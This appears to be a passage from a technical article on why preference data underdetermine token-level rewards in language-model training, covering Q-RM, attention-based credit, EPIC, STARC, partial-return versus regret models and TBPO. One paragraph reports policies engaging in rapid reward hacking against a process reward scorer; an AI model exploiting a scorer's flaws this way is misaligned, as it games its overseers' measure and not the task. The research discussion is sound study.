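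*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the raw-logit reward and adds a potential that removes its soft-value terms, and the offsets with them. The remaining reward is the token's log probability plus the change in the model's divergence from a consensus of its own verified solutions. That divergence is a new potential. If there is no discount and the divergence is zero at finished responses, it can only move credit between the tokens of a response.

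### Q-RM

Q-RM, the token scorer that penalized the wrong number in the GSM8K heatmap, drops the reference model and judges tokens with a separate network. Chen and colleagues start from a softmax policy with logits $Z(s,a)$ and assume that preferences depend on the average reward per token. A token's log probability is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator (the partition function). Computing that denominator requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

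To avoid this, they subtract the largest logit at each position and prove that the remaining logarithm lies between zero and the policy's entropy. They then assume that the entropy is close to zero. In support, they measured an average of about 0.078 with Llama-2-70B-Chat. The largest logits and a term for unequal lengths go into a single constant, which they set to 2. The model that they fit is

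$$P(y^w\succ y^l)=\sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z^w-\bar Z^l)-2\big),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average logit along a response.

The term they drop is small, but dropping it removes the requirement that probabilities sum to one, which had acted as a normalization. Adding $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the logits, with a potential of zero at the prompt, now leaves both averages and therefore the loss unchanged. In the two-token example, versions 1 and 2 would fit equally well, and which one training produces would depend on the network and the optimizer.

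Because of the constant, the formula also gives each of two responses with equal averages a 12 per cent chance of beating the other, although the two chances should sum to 100 per cent. The constant acts as a margin that the preferred response must exceed, so differences in score no longer translate directly into win rates.

To justify using the scores as Q-values, Chen and colleagues prove that, for an exact softmax policy, a token's logit and its optimal Q-value differ from their respective averages at a prefix by the same amount. But a potential shift of the trained scores changes the contrast between two tokens at the same prefix that leave the response unfinished, without changing the loss. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues standardize the scores over a batch. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, then uses each token's standardized score in place of its whole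 future return. The update therefore depends on the potential, as it does with a discount factor of zero.

Q-RM nevertheless performs well. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 70-billion-parameter scorers. The Llama model scored 45.33 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward signal | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
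| One score per response | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Attention-based credit | 46.72 | 45.81 |
| DPO log ratio | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

With PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, Q-RM needed about one twelfth of the training samples to match the single-score model on GSM8K. Q-RM also outperformed that model when the scorer and the policy both had 8 billion parameters.

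The advantage was less consistent on AlpacaEval 2. Q-RM had the highest win rate with REINFORCE, 29.34 per cent, but with PPO it reached 27.24 per cent, behind an older scorer's 28.93 per cent. The older scorer passes each logit through a sigmoid or softplus function before averaging. Both functions output only positive values, so it gives even bad tokens positive rewards.

The single-score model and the DPO log ratios ranked pairs of GSM8K solutions more accurately than Q-RM but trained weaker policies. Accuracy at ranking whole solutions is therefore a poor guide to how useful token scores are for training.

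### Splitting the total after the fact

A simpler approach scores the finished response and divides the score among its tokens. An even split gives each token $R(x,y)/T$. Attention-based credit, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a network's attention weights to give a larger share to tokens that receive more attention.

Both splits preserve the total, but neither is a per-token reward $r(s,a)$. Under the even split, the first B in the example gets zero if A follows and −1.099 if another B follows, even though the prefix and the token are the same. Attention weights over the whole response can also make a token's share depend on the words that come after it.

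Averaging each token's value over the possible continuations makes it depend only on the prefix and the token, but the values then add up to the wrong sequence totals. If the second token is uniformly distributed, a first B gets −0.549, a second B after it gets −1.099, and every other token gets zero. With these values, BA is preferred to BB 75 per cent of the time instead of 90, and AA is preferred to BA 63 per cent of the time instead of 50.

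The split also changes training if each token's update uses the sum of rewards from that token onwards. After a first B, the choice between A and B now affects only half of the penalty. With the KL penalty and $\beta=1$, the best policy at that prefix would repeat B 25 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. In the mathematics results above, attention-based credit did no better than a single score with PPO and did worse than a single score with REINFORCE.

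Blame that depends on later text may still be suitable for an explanation. Readers who dislike repetition don't object to the first B of BA, but they may well hold both Bs of BB responsible. The even split assigns blame the same way, which no function of the prefix can do. But preferences don't identify the even split any more than they identify any other division of the total.

### Comparing two reward functions

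Normalizations also help decide whether two rewards differ in substance. Versions 1 and 2 predict identical choices, but their correlation across the example's six tokens is exactly zero. Converting both to the sum-to-zero form makes their columns identical. Researchers call this kind of conversion *canonicalization*.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, canonicalizes two rewards and then measures their correlation. Its averages combine states with independently drawn next states, which in text would pair a prefix with a continuation that cannot follow it. If an analyst writes token rewards only as functions of the prefix and the token, EPIC generally doesn't remove a potential shift.

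STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a 2023 framework by Skalse and others, allows canonicalizations that account for the actual transitions, then rescales the results before measuring the distance between them. One option subtracts a fixed policy's value before each action and adds its value afterward. This is GenPQR's rule with $g(s)=0$ and that policy as $\mu$. For preference data, the rescaling removes too much, because it treats a reward and its double as equal.

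### A normalization, not a restriction

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", which is right about what the model can represent. Every equivalence class contains exactly one reward that assigns zero to the anchor, so the assumption doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences or any optimal policy.

A second condition at the same prefix would restrict which preferences the reward can represent. If A is the anchor, the reward for B as the first token equals the total reward of BA minus the total reward of AA. Requiring that reward to be zero as well would exclude all readers who prefer one of those two responses to the other.

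A harmless assumption becomes a factual claim once someone interprets the resulting rewards as what annotators valued. Suppose readers dislike the first B and welcome the A that corrects it, as in version 2. An analyst who anchors A at zero will recover version 1 and report that only the repetition is bad. Every prediction about complete responses will still be correct, so comparing more of them will not reveal the mistake.

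Rust could use the price of an engine to justify an anchor, and a firm's accounts can show that it earned nothing in a market it never entered. Geng and colleagues use this kind of outside knowledge to prove that their estimator recovers the true reward when the transitions are known. Nobody has a comparable record of how much readers value the word "the" after a given prefix, or how much they value stopping there.

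The choice of anchor also matters when the task changes. If the model becomes able to delete tokens, writing A as the first token and then deleting it earns no reward when A is the anchor, but earns 2.197 each time when B is the anchor.

A unique per-token reward also doesn't show that annotators valued individual tokens. The GenPQR paper notes that the normalized reward remains well defined even if annotators didn't choose as the model assumes. If they judged each response by its overall impression, the method would still return a number for every token.

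## Feedback and assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Anchoring A and anchoring B give different token rewards from the same data, and neither adds knowledge about readers. To learn which member of the equivalence class describes readers, an analyst needs either data for which the members make different predictions or an assumption about readers that only some members satisfy.

### Comparing unfinished responses

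People can compare parts of a response as well as complete responses. Skalse and colleagues study comparisons of arbitrary *fragments*, which are runs of consecutive steps that can start anywhere and have any length, including zero. Their Theorem 3.8 covers people who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the summed reward of each fragment. Unlimited comparisons of these fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. The rewards of impossible transitions, such as a step to a prefix that lacks the token just written, remain undetermined. A token reward $r(s,a)$ covers only possible steps, so these comparisons determine it completely for text.

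The proof compares one token with nothing. An empty fragment has a sum of zero, so people prefer the single token $a$ after prefix $s$ with probability $p=\sigma(r(s,a))$, and therefore

$$r(s,a)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If they prefer the token to the empty fragment one time in ten, its reward is −2.197.

Comparing unfinished responses with complete ones gives the same information as asking people whether one word is better than no word, which would be an odd question. A potential shift changes the summed reward of an unfinished response ending at $s$ by $\Phi(s)-\Phi(x)$, and that of every complete response by $-\Phi(x)$. The gap between the two changes by $\Phi(s)$, so measuring the gap fixes the potential at $s$. One such comparison for each unfinished prefix, including the empty response, fixes all the free numbers. The two-token example needs three comparisons, such as the empty response,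 A and B, each against AA.

Versions 1 and 2 predict different win rates for the unfinished responses A and B. Version 1 gives both first tokens a reward of zero, so each response wins half the time. Version 2 gives the first B a reward of −2.197, so A wins 90 per cent of the time. Version 3 gives the first B a reward of +1, so A wins only 27 per cent of the time.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the theorem depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in people's choices and on unlimited data. Without noise, fragment comparisons reveal only an ordering of the fragments. Because an empty fragment has zero reward, that ordering would still show whether each token's reward is positive, negative or zero, which comparisons of complete responses never show.

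### Reward so far or regret

Theorem 3.8 assumes the *partial return* model, in which people judge a fragment by the reward it has already collected. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they believe this is rarely accurate, because people also consider where a fragment starts and where it is heading. An earlier paper by Knox and others, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), illustrates the problem with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has no penalty. The other escapes a crash with a scrape, for which it is penalised. The partial return model favours the first car, though most people would probably prefer to be in the second.

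The papers propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest possible sum of remaining rewards after prefix $s$, with zero for finished responses. The *optimal advantage* of a token is

$$A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The advantage is zero for a best choice and negative for any other. Regret is the negative of the sum of these advantages. The regret model uses the sum of advantages where the partial return model uses the sum of rewards.

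For a complete response, the values in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^*(s_t,a_t)=R(x,y)+V^*(s_{T+1})-V^*(x)=R(x,y)-V^*(x).$$

Subtracting the same constant from two responses to the same prompt doesn't change how they compare, so both models predict the same choices. Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't show which model people follow, however many there are. But if a response stops at an unfinished prefix $s$, the sum of advantages also includes $V^*(s)$, the value of the best continuation.

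The table gives the probability that a reader prefers the unfinished response A to the unfinished response B.

| How the reader judges | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward so far | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| By regret | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By the reward so far plus the average outcome of a random next token | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only readers who judge by the reward so far give answers that separate the versions. A potential shift lowers $V^*(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which leaves every optimal advantage unchanged. Regret-based answers therefore reveal the optimal advantages, which unlimited comparisons of complete responses determine anyway. In the example, these advantages equal the rewards in version 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes partial return will fit these answers perfectly and conclude that version 1 is true, even if the readers' rewards are those of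 version 2. Knox and colleagues credit the regret model with an identifiability property that partial return lacks, but that property can't extend to the rewards of individual tokens.

A reader may also expect a continuation other than the best one. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a fragment's score as its reward plus a value for its last state that reflects what the person believes will follow. *SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret. It assumes that people understand how the policy they are evaluating behaves and extrapolate from what they see.

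When the model includes readers' beliefs, even a clear preference between A and B is hard to interpret. If readers choose A 90 per cent of the time, they don't follow the regret model, which predicts a tie. They may dislike the first B, as in version 2, or they may dislike only the repetition and feel certain that a second B is coming. More generally, for responses to one prompt, we can shift the reward by any potential and subtract the same potential from the beliefs without changing any choice.

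### What happens if developers assume the wrong model

Knox and colleagues tested the consequences in gridworlds, small simulated tasks where an agent moves between cells with rewards and penalties. They generated preferences with the regret model, then fitted a reward to them as if they were based on partial return. The fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward.

Using exact optimal advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The highest optimal advantage in every state is zero, and their Theorem 3.1 shows that when the highest reward in every state is zero, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. Estimated advantages meet this condition only roughly. The errors mattered when the agent could move in a loop, because a loop with a positive total reward makes it worthwhile never to finish. In 75 of 1,080 runs, planning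 with the estimates as rewards performed differently from taking the action with the highest estimate. The sign of the best loop's total reward, together with whether the optimal policy ends the task, correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those 75.

Two other results favour the mistaken approach. When the training fragments included zero-reward steps after the end of a task, the highest estimate in each state moved closer to zero. Over 100 gridworlds, a learning agent also improved faster with the estimated advantages as its reward than with the true reward.

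Text generation has no loops, because each token makes the prefix longer, but responses can end at different lengths. Knox and colleagues compare only fragments of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward changes none of their comparisons. If a developer learned token rewards this way, the data would not determine whether each extra token raises or lowers the total reward, and the model might write too much or too little.

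The preferences in these experiments came from a formula. Knox and colleagues report that the regret model fitted an earlier set of human preferences better than partial return did, but that result is not evidence about unfinished text. Annotators' habits may also be open to influence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines how training people and rewording the question can bring their answers closer to a chosen model.

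Even complete responses are harder to compare in a conversation, because each reply is only part of the dialogue. An annotator may prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the rest of the conversation will go better. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually ignore later turns when they train on such judgments. Under the regret model, ignoring them is correct because the learned score is already an optimal advantage for the reply. That score still doesn't provide rewards for the reply's individual tokens.

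Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity. Suppose people judge complete writing sessions in which the writer has a delete key, and deleting has a reward of zero. Regret and partial return agree about complete sessions, so this design avoids the dispute between them. One writer produces AA directly, and another writes B, deletes it and then produces AA. Version 1 predicts a tie, while version 2 predicts that people prefer the direct session 90 per cent of the time. The test works only if people care about the writing process at all, and it assumes that deleting has zero reward.

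### Outcome scores and step labels

By Theorem 3.7, exact scores for complete responses would determine only the potential at the prompt. A mark for whether the final answer is correct contains even less information.

Some step labels are outcome scores in another form. Math-Shepherd's labels depend only on the outcomes of sampled continuations and the choice of model that generates them. They amount to a normalization based on that model's completions, so they can't show which member of the class is right.

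Labels from people who check each step add information that sequence-level preferences lack. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual label, which marks the first wrong step. Every earlier step counts as correct, and later steps have no label because correctness can become ambiguous after an error. They distinguish these labels from scores that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

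To turn correctness into reward, an analyst has to assume how readers value it. Suppose annotators mark only the second B of BB as wrong, and the analyst assumes that correct tokens have zero reward. The totals then fix the penalty at −2.197. The label alone couldn't determine this value because it doesn't show how serious the mistake is.

The assumption about correct tokens can easily fail. Readers may dislike a step that is true but repeats the question, or enjoy one that is unusually clear. They may also rate a solution that corrects its own error as highly as a flawless one. If the error has a negative reward, some later part of that solution must have a positive reward to offset it, but a label for the first error doesn't show which part.

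Accurate labels also don't guarantee a good training signal. When Gadetsky and colleagues used step scores as rewards, a scorer trained on ground-truth labels was prone to rapid reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the scorer's flaws. Their own scorer, which learned without correctness labels, held up better. The hacking may reflect flaws in the trained scorer more than in the labels.

### Token-level optimality from whole-response pairs

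Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, aim to learn the best choice at every prefix using only ordinary comparisons of complete responses. Their method, TBPO, assumes a Bradley-Terry model for tokens. At position $t$, the token of the winning response beats the token of the losing response with probability

$$\sigma(S_t^w-S_t^l),$$

where $S_t^w$ and $S_t^l$ are the scores of the two tokens, which usually follow different prefixes. Each score is either the expected total of the remaining rewards when the reference model writes the rest (TBPO-Q), or the corresponding advantage (TBPO-A). The probability that one beginning beats another is the product of the token probabilities up to that point.

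This product is not a consistent probability. If two responses of two tokens have equal scores at both positions, each token wins with probability one half, so each response beats the other with probability one quarter. These two probabilities sum to one half, but they should sum to one.

Theorem 4.3 concerns a loss that matches the model's token probabilities to the token-level preference odds. With enough model capacity and data that cover every case, minimizing this loss gives the policy that, at each prefix, maximizes the expected reference advantage minus a KL penalty. DPO has a different target. In the two-token example with $\beta=1$, this policy starts with B 25 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for an optimal DPO model.

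Nobody has observed the token-level odds that the theorem requires. Theorem 4.4 replaces them with a loss that developers can compute from ordinary pairs. Its proof starts with an average over which *beginning* wins and, in the last step, substitutes an average over which *complete response* wins. This substitution supplies the missing information by treating the response that wins overall as the winner at every position.

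In the example, how often a first token of A wins depends on which continuations readers compare. Suppose they compare all pairs of responses equally often. AA and AB each tie with BA and beat BB 90 per cent of the time, so responses that start with A beat those that start with B 70 per cent of the time. A lookup table that minimizes the computable loss would then start with B 30 per cent of the time, not the 25 per cent in Theorem 4.3. The first A would win 90 per cent of the time if the data contained only AA against BB, and half the time if they contained only AB against BA.

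Nguyen and colleagues deny that they merely copy the label to every token, arguing that it induces comparisons between longer and longer beginnings of the two responses. They also add a weight that corrects for differences between the two prefixes. The weight has no effect at the first token, where both prefixes are the prompt and the weight is one.

The method still trains good models. On six general-ability benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 66.24 with DPO, 67.91 with TDPO (an earlier token-level variant), 70.38 with TBPO-Q and 70.50 with TBPO-A. On school mathematics, TBPO-A raised accuracy from DPO's 74.20 per cent to 79.22 per cent. Fixing the weight at one lowered the average to 68.37, which is still above DPO and TDPO, so the correction seems to help but does not account for the whole gain. Training took 41 to 54 per cent longer than with DPO. All of these tests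 grade complete answers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not collect judgments of single tokens or the beginnings of answers that could check their preference model.

### Assumptions about the reward itself

An assumption about the reward can take the place of missing data. Suppose that no token has a positive reward and that the best response totals zero. AA, AB and BA all total zero, so every token in them must have zero reward, because no positive reward could offset a negative one. The first B in BB also begins BA, so its reward is zero and the whole penalty of −2.197 must fall on the second B, as in version 1.

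The result is unique because every prefix in the example can still lead to a response with no penalty. If readers disliked BA as much as BB, the first B could have any reward from −2.197 to zero, and the next token's reward would be the remainder. The theorem by Knox and colleagues uses a stricter assumption, that the best next token at every prefix has a reward of exactly zero. This leaves only the optimal advantage in each class, so the result would be unique in this case too.

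These assumptions may be false, and comparisons of complete responses can't reveal this because every class contains a member that satisfies them. If readers dislike the first B and give credit to an A that rescues the response, version 2 is correct, but the analyst will still report version 1.

Comparisons can refute other assumptions, such as the assumption that a token's reward doesn't depend on the prefix. Under that assumption, the tie between AA and AB requires A and B to have equal rewards, but BA's lead over BB requires A's reward to be 2.197 higher than B's. Both can't be true, so the comparisons rule the assumption out. When an assumption could have failed this way and didn't, we have some reason to trust it, which we don't have for an assumption that fits every possible dataset.

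### Reporting every compatible reward

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report the whole set of rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it the *feasible set*. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary member and proceed as if it were the true reward. They propose instead to choose the answer $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$:

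$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from answering $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The minimum measures how uninformative the data are for a particular question. This approach measures how much the ambiguity can change a result, whereas Skalse and colleagues ask only whether it can.

The worst-case error for the difference in total reward between BA and BB is zero, because every member of the class gives 2.197. The error for the first B's reward has no upper limit unless the analyst bounds the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1. In the example, suppose the totals are exact and each token's reward lies between −3 and 3. The first B's reward can then be anywhere from −3 to 0.803, since a higher value would push the second B's reward below −3. The midpoint, −1.099, minimizes the worst-case error, which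 is 1.902.

A heatmap could show this range instead of a single colour, which would show readers that even the sign is uncertain. The caption would have to state the bound, because the range depends on it. Widening the bound to between −6 and 6 leaves the midpoint unchanged but raises the largest possible error to 4.902.

New data narrow the range of possible rewards only as far as the analyst trusts the model of how people choose. Suppose readers split evenly between the unfinished response B and the complete response AA. If people choose by partial return, the first B must have a reward of zero. If they choose by regret, they would split evenly whatever that reward is, so an analyst who considers both models possible has to keep the full range.
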